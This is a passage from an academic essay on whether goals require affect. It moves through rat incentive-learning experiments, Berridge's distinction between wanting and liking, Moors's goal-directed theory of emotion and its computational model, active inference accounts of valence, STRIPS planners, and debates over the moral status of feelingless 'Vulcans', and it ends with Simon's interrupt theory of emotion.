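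This explanation is reasonable, but it needs independent evidence. Otherwise anyone could protect the theory by classifying every immediate adjustment as Pavlovian. Some exceptions are harder to classify. *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* reports that Shipley and Colwill failed to replicate the thirst result. Their rats favoured the sugar water at once. They had used a weaker solution, and Dickinson and Balleine also found an immediate preference when they tried it. Dickinson and Balleine attribute this to weak sugar water tasting like water, which the rats had often drunk while thirsty. That is plausible, though they proposed it after seeing the result.

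According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour is that an animal fed a food to satiety stops working for it on the first occasion. Incentive learning predicts this, despite the apparent conflict, because the animal tastes the food in its new state while eating until it is full.

*Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* also offers a rival explanation, in which the brain makes two kinds of prediction. One estimates a plan's overall value, is learned from experience, and can span many steps. The other predicts specific bodily reactions, such as salivation or nausea, and fades quickly with delay or distraction. Inborn circuits compare these bodily predictions with current need. In the salt experiment, the signal lasted eight seconds and the salt water followed immediately, so the bodily prediction was strong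 enough to reach those circuits. In the lever experiments, the rat had to press the lever, walk to the food tray and open a flap. If this explanation is right, whether a rat needs a second taste depends largely on how far away the outcome is.

The article retells an experience of Dickinson's that fits this reading. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit, and he gagged when he put it in his mouth. In both readings, a distant goal keeps its old value until a new reaction changes it. They differ over whether deliberate planning is specially cut off from bodily need or is simply too far from the food for the signal to reach it.

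### Wanting and liking

Incentive learning suggests that a pleasant or unpleasant reaction sets the value of a goal. But work by Kent Berridge and his colleagues shows that pleasure in a reward, which Berridge calls "liking", and the drive to get it, which he calls "wanting", can occur separately. In quotation marks, "wanting" means the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on an animal. It need not involve a conscious goal, as Berridge explains in a passage quoted in *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*.

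To separate the two, researchers need a measure of pleasure that doesn't depend on how hard the animal works, so they use facial and bodily reactions to taste. Babies make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, and rats have related reactions, sticking out their tongues rhythmically at sugar and gaping at bitter quinine. Experimenters run a little liquid into the rat's mouth through a tube, so the rat doesn't have to seek or choose anything, and score its reactions from slow-motion video.

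Many neuroscientists once thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of rewards. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) tested this by injecting 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. Most stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, although such rats can still walk, chew and swallow. The results come from 12 rats that ate nothing voluntarily throughout the experiment. Some rats lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the two regions most closely tied to reward.

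Their reactions to sugar and quinine resembled those of healthy rats. They could also learn to dislike a taste that preceded illness, which answers the objection that their reactions were reflexes cut off from the rest of the brain. Diazepam, a sedative that makes food more palatable to rats, increased their positive reactions, as it does in healthy rats. Berridge and Robinson conclude that rats need dopamine for "wanting" a reward but not for "liking" it.

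Wanting can also increase without liking. When Berridge and Valenstein electrically stimulated part of the hypothalamus, a region involved in appetite, rats ate eagerly but showed no more signs of pleasure than they did without stimulation. If anything, they reacted to the food more negatively. Natural hunger, by contrast, increases both eating and positive reactions. *Liking versus Wanting* mentions patients who could stimulate their own brains with a button and pressed it almost continually. They showed little enjoyment and mainly reported an urge to press it again. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* concludes that changing dopamine levels does not reliably change "liking" in animals or people, but does affect how hard animals will work for a reward.

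### Whether this refutes the claim about affect

These results are strong evidence against the view that pleasure drives all pursuit. The rats without dopamine show that enjoying a food is not enough to make an animal seek it, and the stimulated rats sought food more without enjoying it more. But the taste test measures pleasure when the animal receives the food, whereas Carruthers and Shenhav are concerned with affect when it imagines the food. A stimulated rat might expect to enjoy the food and be disappointed each time it eats. The addicts discussed earlier, who seek a drug they no longer expect to enjoy, are therefore a more serious problem for Carruthers's and Shenhav's accounts than the rats.

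The addicts don't refute the broader claim, that some form of affect drives all pursuit, if "wanting" is itself a kind of affect. Wanting has a direction and a strength, and it readies the animal to approach. *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* explicitly adopts this usage, applying "valence" to something closer to motivation than to pleasure. But counting whatever drives pursuit as affect would again make the claim true by definition. To test it, researchers need some other sign of valence, such as reactions to taste, and by that measure the stimulated rats sought food without any added positive affect.

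The dopamine findings also depend on the kind of pursuit studied. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) trained rats to work for sugar water after 3 hours without food. They then gave the rats free sugar water after 23 hours without food, with some rats on a drug that blocks dopamine. The drug abolished the extra approaches to the dispenser that hunger normally causes. Hungrier rats on the drug still licked faster, a sign that the sugar tasted better. They also still learned from the experience. In an unrewarded test the next day, without the drug, they worked harder for the sugar, just as undrugged rats did.

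So dopamine was necessary for the Pavlovian influence but not for learning the goal's value. This result provides the independent evidence that Dickinson and Balleine's division needed. It also means that "wanting" in Berridge's sense may differ from having a deliberate goal, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

### Carruthers's reply

In *Liking versus Wanting*, Carruthers identifies "wanting" with the kind of goal that forms without valence, rather than with a hidden pleasure. He argues that no other account fits addiction. A habit is tied to particular movements, but an addict who usually injects a drug will readily snort it if that is the only way to take it. A sudden emotional urge, such as the urge to run from a bear, doesn't usually lead to the elaborate planning that addicts can show. He attributes the addict's distress to the frustration of the goal, just as a stuck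 window annoys someone who has decided to open it.

His main evidence is incentive learning. He argues that if rats chose by imagining the food and reacting to it, the thought of a food that had made them ill should disgust them, as it does us. Since they keep working for it, he concludes that the sight of the lever or chain must activate the goal directly, using a value stored from earlier rewards.

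This argument has two problems. First, Dickinson's search for watermelon suggests that even in people, thinking of a food doesn't always evoke a newly acquired disgust, at least when they have not yet connected the food with being ill. The rats could be imagining the food and reacting with the pleasure it used to give them. Second, Carruthers treats these rats as examples of "wanting", but Dickinson and Balleine designed their experiments to exclude it. Berridge and Robinson explain that Dickinson and Balleine made sure any cues predicted both foods equally well, so that the pull of a cue could not favour one action over the other.

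Carruthers also cites an experiment by Lau and Passingham, in which a square or a diamond told participants whether to judge a word's meaning or its sound. If the other shape flashed up first, too briefly to see, participants were slower and made more errors, and brain areas for the other task became more active. He infers that the unseen shape gave them a new goal without any anticipated pleasure. But participants already had the goal of following the instructions, and both tasks served it, so the experiment shows at most that a subordinate goal can arise this way.

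Carruthers's proposal is still the most natural description of the addict, and it keeps a role for past affect, because the stored value comes from earlier rewards.

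## Affect as a by-product of pursuing goals

If some goals form without affect, as Carruthers suggests for addiction, affect may depend on goals rather than the other way round. The psychologist Agnes Moors defends this view in her goal-directed theory, which holds that affect arises as people pursue goals. The affective gradient hypothesis instead treats goals as patterns in how affect guides behaviour. On Moors's theory, someone who dreads a deadline already has the goal of meeting it and doubts that they can. In *Emotions as High-Impact Decisions* (2026), she applies the theory to most behaviour and feelings, emotional or not.

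### The goal-directed cycle

Moors (2022), in *Response Evaluation Theories*, describes a cycle that begins when someone compares their situation with an outcome they value. If the two differ, the person forms a second goal, to reduce the discrepancy. *Behavioral Reluctance in Adopting Open Access Publishing* illustrates the options with a cook whose friend dislikes the dinner. The cook can change the dish until the friend likes it, give up on being a good cook, or decide that the friend has strange taste. A cook who decides to change the dish then compares possible actions by expected utility, which is the value of the outcome multiplied by the probability that the action will produce it. The best action becomes an intention, and its result starts the next cycle.

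Affect arises at both steps. A discrepancy feels bad, especially if it is large or the goal is important. Reaching the goal feels good, and so does having an action that is likely to work. The friend's remark therefore hurts, but the cook feels slightly better after remembering that there is a lemon in the fridge. People usually pursue several goals at once, and their overall affect combines the contributions from each goal.

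Feeling good can also be one of these goals. In *Demystifying the Role of Goal-Related Processes in Explaining the Effects of Emotion*, Stussi, Gaudré and Sander apply this to people deciding whether to seek information. Someone who mainly wants to reduce uncertainty will seek information even if it may be bad news, while someone who mainly wants to feel good may avoid it.

The theory differs from appraisal theories, which some builders of architectures such as Soar have adopted. Many appraisal theorists link a pattern of appraisals to a type of response, so that a threat the person can't control produces fear and a tendency to flee. Moors instead thinks people evaluate the particular actions open to them. If the hiker who meets a bear can't escape, fleeing has no expected utility, so on Moors's theory the hiker should not tend to flee, even at first.

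### Goal-directed processes as the default

Most dual-process theorists would disagree about that first reaction. They think a stimulus triggers an emotional response through a stored link, either inborn or learned, and that goal-directed processes at best correct it afterwards. In their view, a father who raises his voice to make a child obey is pursuing a goal, but one who shouts in anger is merely reacting. They usually justify this division by arguing that stored links are simple enough to work without much time or attention.

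Moors, Boddez and De Houwer, in *The power of goal-directed processes*, argue that goal-directed processes are the default in both cases. A process can be goal-directed, as measured by the devaluation test, without slow deliberation. The simplest such process represents one action and one outcome, so it should need little time. It may also use learned associations, which take less effort than applying rules. A relevant goal can partly make up for poor conditions, since words or pictures flashed too briefly to notice have influenced people only when they were relevant to a current goal.

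Moors and colleagues argue that if both kinds of process can be fast, the mind should give priority to the one that usually leads to better results. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a mind need not work in the way that would serve it best. The animals that lost food because they kept approaching the signal for it are a clear counterexample for at least some behaviour.

Moors and colleagues use stored links to explain only two kinds of case. In the first, the person's goal is too general to specify each movement, as when someone driving to work takes the usual turn into a road that has been closed for days. In the second, the person has too little time or attention for even a simple goal-directed process to finish.

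Moors and colleagues explain much apparently irrational behaviour by hidden goals. Aggression that harms the aggressor, for example, may restore their self-esteem, and a rat that keeps working for food it no longer wants may be pursuing another outcome that the experimenter hasn't devalued. They add that even heavily trained animals adjust to devaluation when they can choose between two actions, which suggests that habits need special conditions. But if a hidden goal can explain any action that persists after devaluation, no experiment could refute the theory. To test it, researchers would have to name the goal in advance and show that changing its value changes the behaviour. Moors and colleagues call for such experiments.

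Moors, Fini and colleagues (2019), in *The role of stimulus-driven versus goal-directed processes in fight and flight tendencies*, tried to measure the first reaction directly. Thirty students played a street artist whose money three thieves tried to steal. Fighting stopped one thief, fleeing stopped another, and nothing stopped the third. If control produces a tendency to fight and lack of control a tendency to flee, participants should initially want to fight both thieves they could stop. On about 99 per cent of trials with those two thieves, they chose the response that worked. They often missed the deadline against the unstoppable thief.

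Those choices might reflect a later correction. On other trials, participants only watched. The experimenters stimulated the motor cortex with a pulse 450 milliseconds after a thief appeared and measured the twitch in each index finger. They had trained participants to fight with one hand and flee with the other, so a larger twitch in the fighting hand would indicate an early tendency to fight. But the training had no detectable effect on the twitches. The twitches matched the action that worked only when the experimenters counted the right hand as the fighting hand for everyone, an analysis they chose after seeing the data. A stimulus-driven reaction could also have started and ended before the pulse. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about first reactions, and the experimenters do not consider it conclusive.

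Recalcitrant emotions, which persist against a person's own judgement, are harder to explain. Someone may fear a spider for years while knowing it is harmless. *Some Reflections on the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotion* (2025) accepts that emotions involve decisions but argues that recalcitrance requires a second mechanism. Moors's model includes such a mechanism, stored links, but a shortage of time or attention can hardly explain a fear that lasts for years.

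### The theory as a program

Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, turned the theory into a program. In its simplest form, the agent has one goal and knows what situation it is in. The program then needs five formulas:

- Discrepancy: D = t − f
- Expected utility of an action: u = p × v
- Affect from the comparison: A_D = v if D = 0, and −v × D if D is above 0
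- Affect from selecting an action: A_R = the highest u among the available actions
- Total affect = A_D + A_R

Here *t* is the target, *f* is the agent's current position on the same scale, *p* is the agent's estimate of the probability that an action will completely remove the discrepancy, and *v* is the value of the goal.

In the dice task, the agent's goal is to throw a six, and *v* is 1. In the binary version, any other throw counts as a discrepancy of 5.

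| Moment | From the comparison | From selecting an action | Total affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with no throw available | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| About to throw | −5 | 1/6 | about −4.83 |
| After a six | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| After any other number | −5 | 0 | −5 |

The chance of success improves the agent's affect before the situation improves, so the model needs no separate mechanism for anticipation. In a gradual version, the discrepancy is the distance from six, and the agent's final affect is −1 after a five but −5 after a one. The absolute numbers mean little, because discrepancies range from 0 to 5 and expected utilities only from 0 to 1. For example, an agent certain of throwing a six would still have an affect of −4 beforehand.

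The simulated agent never has to choose, since each situation offers at most one useful action. If the gradual game included a choice, the agent could choose an action with worse expected affect. Suppose it can throw either a fair die or a loaded one that always lands on five. Only complete success counts towards *p*, so the expected utility is 1/6 for the fair die and 0 for the loaded one. The agent throws the fair die, which leaves its affect at about −2.33 on average, although the loaded die would have left it at −1. An agent that moved towards better expected affect, as Shenhav proposes, would throw the loaded die.

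Hilpert and colleagues regard their formulas as provisional, and giving credit for partial success could change this choice. But the agent would still choose by expected utility and would behave the same way if it never added up its affect.

### Affect over several steps

In the corridor task, the agent walks five steps to a goal and has a one-in-ten chance of falling into a trap at each step. In the binary versions it registers no progress until it arrives, while in the gradual versions the discrepancy shrinks with every step. An "oblivious" agent doesn't know about the trap and feels certain of success. An "accurate" agent multiplies the chances of getting through each remaining step, which gives 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, at the start and 0.9 just before the last step. The formulas then give these totals:

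| Version | At the start | One step from the goal | In the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, oblivious | −4 | −4 | −5 |
| Binary, accurate | −4.41 | −4.1 | −5 |
| Gradual, oblivious | −4 | 0 | −8 |
| Gradual, accurate | −4.41 | −0.1 | −8 |

Reaching the goal brings total affect to +2 in every version, because in this task the program still counts an expectancy of 1 on arrival. The gradual trap is worse because it counts as three steps behind the start. Hilpert and colleagues use the two components to distinguish loss (a growing discrepancy) from disappointment (a fall in expected success). In the binary versions, falling into the trap produces only disappointment.

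These profiles seem plausible, but Hilpert and colleagues have only simulated them and have not yet fitted the model to human data. The agent also doesn't learn, and its affect disappears as soon as the situation changes, whereas a person might stay upset for hours.

### Where the value comes from

The agent pursues a six because the programmers set *v* to 1. If they set it to 0, every component of affect would be zero, and so would the expected utility of throwing. The model therefore assumes that some end states are better for the agent than others, without explaining why. Moors's hierarchy of goals only moves the question to the top goal, whose value must still come from somewhere.

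Affect could be the source of a goal, as incentive learning in rats suggests. A defender of Moors's theory could accept this and still hold that affect that arises while pursuing the goal is a by-product. The two explanations conflict only if one of them must cover both the origin of a goal and its pursuit.

### Preferences as expectations

Active inference, a mathematical theory of perception and action, represents value differently. The agent has a model of how situations cause observations, and it revises its beliefs or acts to keep its observations unsurprising under that model. In practice it minimises free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise and is easier to calculate. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, explain that expected states replace desired ones in this theory. They add that a rabbit that expected to visit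 foxes would be less likely to survive.

"Expecting" has an unusual sense here, since people often want things they don't think will happen. *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* (Pattisapu, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) gives its agent one set of probabilities for what it predicts and another for what it prefers. The utility of an observation is the logarithm of its probability in the second set. The agent selects plans that it predicts will yield high utility or useful information.

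The preferred probabilities thus function as a goal. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) reports simulations of two interventions, neither of which requires the agent to feel anything. Changing the agent's preferences changed which outcomes it sought, and changing the precision of its evidence changed what it perceived and how it used that evidence.

### Valence as a signal about the agent's model

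In active inference, valence usually reflects how well the agent's model performs, but researchers define it in different ways. Joffily and Coricelli define it as the rate at which free energy falls, so it is positive when observations increasingly fit the agent's expectations and negative when they increasingly violate them. Negative valence suggests that the world has changed and makes the agent learn faster from new observations.

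Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Deeply Felt Affect*, instead link valence to the agent's confidence in its model of its own actions. Valence rises when events make the agent more confident in its plans. They tested this in a simulated T-shaped maze in which the reward later moved. Pattisapu and colleagues report that positive valence made the agent take more risks, and that the agent became more cautious after the reward moved. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) reports that using valence to adjust confidence improved the agent's performance in a similar task. Affect is more than a by-product in this model because it changes later choices, although the agent's preferences still come first. Hesp and colleagues proposed fitting their model to human behaviour and brain activity as a next step.

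Pattisapu and colleagues use a simpler definition:

valence = utility of what the agent observes − utility it expected

An agent looking for its wallet might give finding it a preferred probability of 0.9 and not finding it 0.1. If it is 95 per cent sure the wallet is in the next room, finding it there produces a valence of only about +0.1, and not finding it about −2.1. If it gives the room a 20 per cent chance, the values are about +1.8 and −0.4. In simulations by Pattisapu and colleagues, an agent with a confident but wrong belief about an object's location became "angry" when the object wasn't there and "relaxed" when it turned up elsewhere. When the object was missing altogether, an agent that allowed for that possibility calmed down, while one that assumed the object must be somewhere swung between anger and depression. The researchers based these labels on the agent's valence and arousal,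 using its uncertainty as the measure of arousal.

In Moors's dice task, by contrast, a six brings the agent to +1 however likely it was. Its likelihood affects only the size of the jump, which is 5.83 if the chance of a six was one in six and 5 if a six was certain. Moors, Van de Cruys and Pourtois compare the two approaches in *Comparison of the determinants for positive and negative affect* (2021). They describe the goal-directed theory as using only goal-related factors, and predictive processing, the family that includes active inference, as using only expectation-related factors. The contrast is less sharp for Pattisapu's agent, because a surprise has no valence for that agent unless it prefers some observations to others.

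*Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) extends this definition to a simulated driver and deliberately prevents plans the driver doesn't carry out from changing valence. Carruthers would object, because he holds that people choose by reacting to options they have only imagined. In the driving model, valence measures how the current course is going, and the driver chooses between courses using preferences the modeller supplied.

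Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, takes the reference point for valence to be roughly death, the state in which a system can no longer respond to anything, rather than a goal the modeller chose. A self-sustaining system feels good when its internal signals show it moving away from that state and bad when they show it moving towards it. This gives hunger and pain a reference point, but it is much less clear how it could explain the value of a grant application, or of a cause for which someone is willing to die.

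## Agents with goals but no feelings

The simulated agent in Hilpert and colleagues' program would make the same choices if it never added up its affect. Planning programs, which researchers have built since around 1970, have no affect at all, so they are the simplest case against the claim that goals need affect.

### Goals in planning programs

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a planner for a robot that moves around and rearranges objects. The program represents the robot's surroundings as a list of logical statements. Its goal is another statement, which the robot has to make true. For example, "push a box to place b" becomes "there is a box at b". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are statements to add to the list or delete from it.

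Suppose the robot is at a and the only box is at c. The program would plan roughly like this:

1. It tries to prove the goal from the list and fails, because no box is at b.
2. It looks for an action that would help and finds that pushing the box from c to b would.
3. The robot can push the box only if it is at c too, so being at c becomes a subgoal.
4. Going from a to c achieves the subgoal. The program deletes "the robot is at a" from a copy of the list and adds "the robot is at c".
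5. Pushing the box is now possible, and the program can prove the goal from the list that results. The plan is to go to c and then push the box to b.

The program represents a future situation and, once connected to the robot, is disposed to bring it about, so it has a preferred end state. It would also change its plan at once if someone changed the goal or corrected its information about what pushing does. Rats show the same kind of flexibility when they pass the devaluation test. But nothing in the program is positive or negative to any degree, because it can only prove the goal or fail to prove it.

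STRIPS could not choose between the two jobs because it doesn't rank outcomes, but a program with a utility function can. If its utilities equal the amounts of money, job A is worth 20 and job B is worth 42, so the program takes B. These numbers differ from valence, which has a positive and a negative side, because their signs don't affect the choice. If 100 is subtracted from the utility of every outcome, A is worth −80 and B is worth −58, and the program still takes B. A utility function needs only an order of outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Calling any such ranking "affect" would again make the claim true by definition.

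### Borrowed goals

A common reply is that the planner's goal isn't its own. The programmers want the box at b, and the program only carries out their wishes, just as a calculator has no interest in the sum it works out.

But human goals have an outside source too. Evolution made food attractive to hungry people and made most people want others to like them, and nobody chose these goals. If an outside source makes a goal borrowed, many human goals are borrowed. Evolution, unlike a programmer, has no wishes for us to carry out, but parents often deliberately teach a child to value honesty, and the value can still become the child's own. And if the programmers let a random number generator choose the program's goal, that goal would express nobody's wishes but would hardly belong to the program any more than one they chose themselves.

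A better reason to deny that the planner owns its goal is that the planner can't question that goal. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, lists conditions that would be enough to make an agent autonomous, or self-governing. The agent must reflect on what to do, judge fairly reliably what is worth doing, and act accordingly. It also needs the right history. For example, it might have to be free of behaviour-controlling values that it can't give up and that it acquired by a process that bypassed its control over its own mind. STRIPS plainly isn't autonomous in this sense. The condition about history, applied strictly, might also exclude many people, since they can't give up all their inherited desires, but Mogensen doesn't claim that autonomy requires this condition.

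None of these conditions requires affect. A designer could also build a robot that felt pleasure whenever a box was at b, but the designer would have supplied that pleasure, just as a person supplies the goal in STRIPS. So the reply may show that simple planners lack autonomy, but it gives no reason to think that affect would make them autonomous.

### Philosophical Vulcans

A critic could still say that a program without consciousness only behaves as if it had goals. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers avoids this objection by using Vulcans, which Smithies also discusses. These are hypothetical conscious beings that perceive, think and act without any feelings. They are named after the *Star Trek* species, though Mr Spock himself has some emotions. Chalmers knows of no human without feelings. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who can't feel pain and has little or no fear, anxiety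 or sadness, doesn't qualify because she has many positive experiences.

A Vulcan wouldn't eat good food for enjoyment, but according to Chalmers, it could still try to advance science or help those around it because it judges these goals to be important. Chalmers is mainly interested in whether a Vulcan would matter morally, which is a separate question from whether it could pursue ends and have reasons for doing so. However, several answers to the moral question depend on what a Vulcan can do.

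If every goal requires conscious affect, Chalmers's description of the Vulcan is incoherent, because it gives the Vulcan goals but no conscious affect. A conscious being without feelings might still be possible, but it would understand the world without pursuing anything. Chalmers quotes Kant saying much the same about rational beings without pleasure or displeasure, who would know all objects "without being moved by them". In *Emotion and Logic*, McGinn doubts that such a being could even reason. He argues that reasoning is directed at a goal and so needs a motive, such as a love of logic or the pleasure of doing it well. But STRIPS constructs proofs without any love of logic. McGinn would have to show either that this isn't reasoning or that a motive must be an emotion.

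If goals need valence but the valence can be unfelt, the Vulcan is coherent. Chalmers defines Vulcans as lacking conscious affect, but a Vulcan's brain might still sort outcomes into good and bad without the Vulcan feeling anything. Such a Vulcan wouldn't be a counterexample to the broad claim that goals need valence. A counterexample would have to pursue its goals on judgement alone, without even unfelt valence.

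Chalmers defends motivation without affect by pointing out that people do many mundane things without pleasure, and that neuroscientists distinguish "wanting" from "liking". This evidence is weaker than it looks. Most addicts who no longer like a drug presumably liked it once, whereas a Vulcan has never liked anything. "Wanting" is also quite different from judging that science is important.

Chalmers needs to show only that agents with goals but no feelings are possible in principle, and planning programs are better evidence for this than addicts are. They show that a goal can guide a search in a system without valence, and it is hard to see why such a system would lose its goal if it became conscious. Even philosophers who hold a Humean theory of motivation can accept this. Mogensen notes that two of the theory's prominent defenders, David Lewis and Michael Smith, don't define desire in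 terms of affect. A third, Neil Sinhababu, does, but he restricts the theory to human psychology.

### Whether a Vulcan has reasons

Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, accepts that a Vulcan might behave exactly as we do but denies that its motives would justify anything it did. In his view, a Vulcan's motives, however complicated, give it no more justification than a man has for turning on every radio he sees.

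The obvious difference is that the Vulcan thinks its goal is worthwhile. Smithies replies that if this belief is unjustified, it can't justify an action, and if it is justified, it only passes on the justification of whatever supports it. Justification has to start somewhere, and he thinks it can start with pleasure, because someone who is pleased by the thought of an outcome for its own sake needs no further reason to be pleased.

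Chalmers objects that the same argument would count against beliefs about mathematics. Philosophers have several ways to stop that regress, such as appealing to beliefs that need no further support, and these might work for beliefs about value too. Mogensen suggests that intuition, perception or testimony could justify beliefs about value, and thinks that either a feeling or a judgement of value can make an action sensible.

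Chalmers and Mogensen have the stronger argument here. A Vulcan with good grounds for believing that a vaccine will save lives, and that saving lives is worthwhile, has a reason to work on the vaccine, even if its belief only transmits that reason and doesn't create it. Smithies is right that justification must start somewhere, but he hasn't shown that it can start only with pleasure. If it can start elsewhere, a Vulcan could have reasons as well as goals.

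### Whether a Vulcan matters morally

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to avoid an hour's drive, and wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one human. He would, however, sacrifice five "zombies", which resemble humans but are not conscious, to save one human. He therefore leans towards the view that moral status requires consciousness, and he firmly rejects the view that it requires affect.

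He also asks about humans whose pleasures and pains are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it seems odd that losing the last trace of feeling would make such a difference. If they matter much less, then unemotional people matter less than emotional ones, which he finds monstrous. The challenge is reasonable but not decisive, because someone could hold that a being needs feeling to have something to lose, and that even the faintest feeling is enough.

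Smithies holds roughly that view. He doesn't trust the intuition about killing Vulcans, because it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for a quicker commute, and a rainforest matters only through its effects on other beings. Mogensen answers that we can imagine a world in which no being with feelings values Vulcans, and killing them for trivial reasons still seems wrong. Smithies's main argument doesn't depend on the intuition:

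1. A being has moral status only if its life can go well or badly for it.
2. Its life can do so only if it has desires or similar attitudes that justify its actions.
3. Such attitudes justify actions only by disposing it to feel pleasure.
4. So a being that can't feel pleasure has no moral status.

Smithies supports the second premise by describing the Blob, a creature that drifts along the ocean floor. It has conscious perceptions and thoughts but is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. Nothing seems good or bad for it. Chalmers is unsure whether a creature with only simple sensations matters, but he is fairly confident that one with conscious thought does. The Blob example doesn't settle whether Vulcans matter, however, because a Vulcan has projects. To exclude Vulcans, Smithies needs the third premise, his disputed claim about reasons.

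Luke Roelofs takes the middle position that moral status requires consciousness that can motivate. Roelofs's argument, quoted in Shepherd's *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, is that a being matters if and only if it has morally significant interests, that its interests must be able to motivate it, and that this kind of motivation requires consciousness. The view grants moral status to a Vulcan whose conscious judgements move it to act, but not to the Blob. Chalmers finds this more plausible than requiring affect, but thinks it might exclude "pure thinkers", conscious minds that contemplate mathematics with no motivation to act. He concedes that they may at least want to think.

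Shepherd asks why the motivation must be conscious. A zombie version of a Vulcan, which lacks consciousness, would have the same goals and plans, and could ask others to respect them. If the Vulcan matters morally because it knows what is valuable and plans accordingly, the zombie seems to matter too. Shepherd is tempted to accept this conclusion, though he is also drawn to the opposite view, that a Vulcan is only an interesting machine. STRIPS wouldn't gain moral status in either case, because it has no knowledge of value. Shepherd's argument is a serious problem for anyone who bases a Vulcan's moral status on its agency but denies that status to zombies.

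Mogensen distinguishes concern for a being's welfare from respect for its autonomy. He thinks that welfare requires affect, because nothing can be good for someone who feels nothing about it. Autonomy doesn't require affect, and it can be enough to give a being moral status. Slipping meat into a vegan housemate's lentil stew wrongs her even if the protein does her good. In the same way, people could wrong a Vulcan, an agent with goals but no feelings, by interfering with its projects or killing it, although they couldn't harm it. On this view, people should leave a Vulcan free to pursue its projects, but it would have less claim on their help. Similarly, someone who needs money for food has a claim to help that someone who wants money to give to their church does not.

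Mogensen's explanation of why killing a Vulcan would be wrong is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on anything being good for the Vulcan. It also fits the common view that killing a depressed person is no less wrong than killing a happy one. But he leaves open whether autonomy requires consciousness, so he doesn't fully answer Shepherd. In *Desire fulfilment and consciousness*, Mogensen argues that there are also good grounds for giving moral standing to the reverse of a Vulcan, a being with emotions but no consciousness.

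Others think a Vulcan has a welfare of zero, which is different from having none. *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) argues that we would have strong reasons to give a Vulcan the capacity for feeling for its own sake, whereas making a zombie conscious would be more like creating someone new. Van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, makes a similar point about Constanze, a patient whose illness leaves her experiences with no overall value to her. Withholding an easy cure would wrong her, even if she had been born with the condition. Van der Deijl concludes that consciousness gives a being moral status by giving it a level of welfare, even if that level is zero.

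Chalmers thinks developers may well build conscious AI systems before they build any with conscious affect. If moral status required affect, people could treat conscious systems without it as tools, which he thinks might be a moral catastrophe.

### If only human goals need affect

Humans might need affect to have goals even if agents in general do not. This would make a large difference to some of these views and almost none to others, as the table shows for affect understood as conscious feeling.

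| | If every agent's goals need feeling | If only human goals need feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | A Vulcan has no goals but still matters if it can think | A Vulcan can pursue goals and matters about as much as a human |
| Roelofs | A Vulcan has no motivation, so it doesn't matter | A Vulcan matters if its conscious judgements motivate it |
| Smithies | A Vulcan doesn't matter | A Vulcan can act, but without justification, and still doesn't matter |
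| Shepherd | Neither Vulcans nor zombies can matter because of their goals | If a Vulcan matters because of its goals, so does a zombie |
| Mogensen | A Vulcan can't be autonomous | An autonomous Vulcan deserves respect but has no welfare |

Smithies's conclusion is the same in both columns because he is concerned with what justifies action, not what causes it. Whether a Vulcan matters morally also has no bearing on whether it can act, so even if killing one would be monstrous, that is not evidence that it could pursue a goal.

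Planning programs and Vulcans can't refute the claim that humans depend on affect, since that dependence may come from how human brains work. But the poor decisions of patients with dulled emotions, which Clore cites, don't establish the claim either. Brain damage can impair two abilities that rely on the same mechanism, even if neither needs the other.

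## Choosing and interrupting goals: how drives direct deliberation

A planner like STRIPS works only on the goal it is given. A person comparing two jobs may also want lunch and company, and will have to stop if the kitchen catches fire. A theory of human deliberation therefore has to explain how people with many needs choose one goal and when they drop it for another. Several theories explain both through emotions or through drives, which are standing needs whose strength varies with the situation.

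### Emotion as an interruption

In the 1960s, the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that computer models of thinking, unlike people, had no emotions and served only one motive at a time. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1967) largely accepted the criticism and proposed a remedy. He assumed that the mind does roughly one thing at a time, but thought it could still serve many needs, without any emotion, by putting its goals in a queue. Work on a goal ends when the agent achieves it, achieves it well enough, runs out of time or has tried every method it knows. One goal can also include several criteria, as when people who want dinner usually also want it cooked and legally obtained.

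A queue fails when a need can't wait, so Simon added an interrupt system that monitors for urgent conditions while the main reasoning continues. When it detects one, it sets the current goal aside and starts on a new one. A sudden noise, a worrying memory or a bodily need can trigger it. Hunger, for example, grows with the time since the last meal and interrupts once it passes a threshold.

Simon identified emotion with this interruption. He assumed that interruption leads to bodily arousal and that arousal leads to feelings, but he said little about feelings. He thought that interruptions are mostly useful. For example, a trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft starts a long, well-organised series of actions. Emotion becomes disruptive when the stimulus is so persistent that it keeps interrupting the response as well. Practice reduces the need for interruptions, and so reduces emotion.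 A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road, while a skilled one can talk and ride at the same time.

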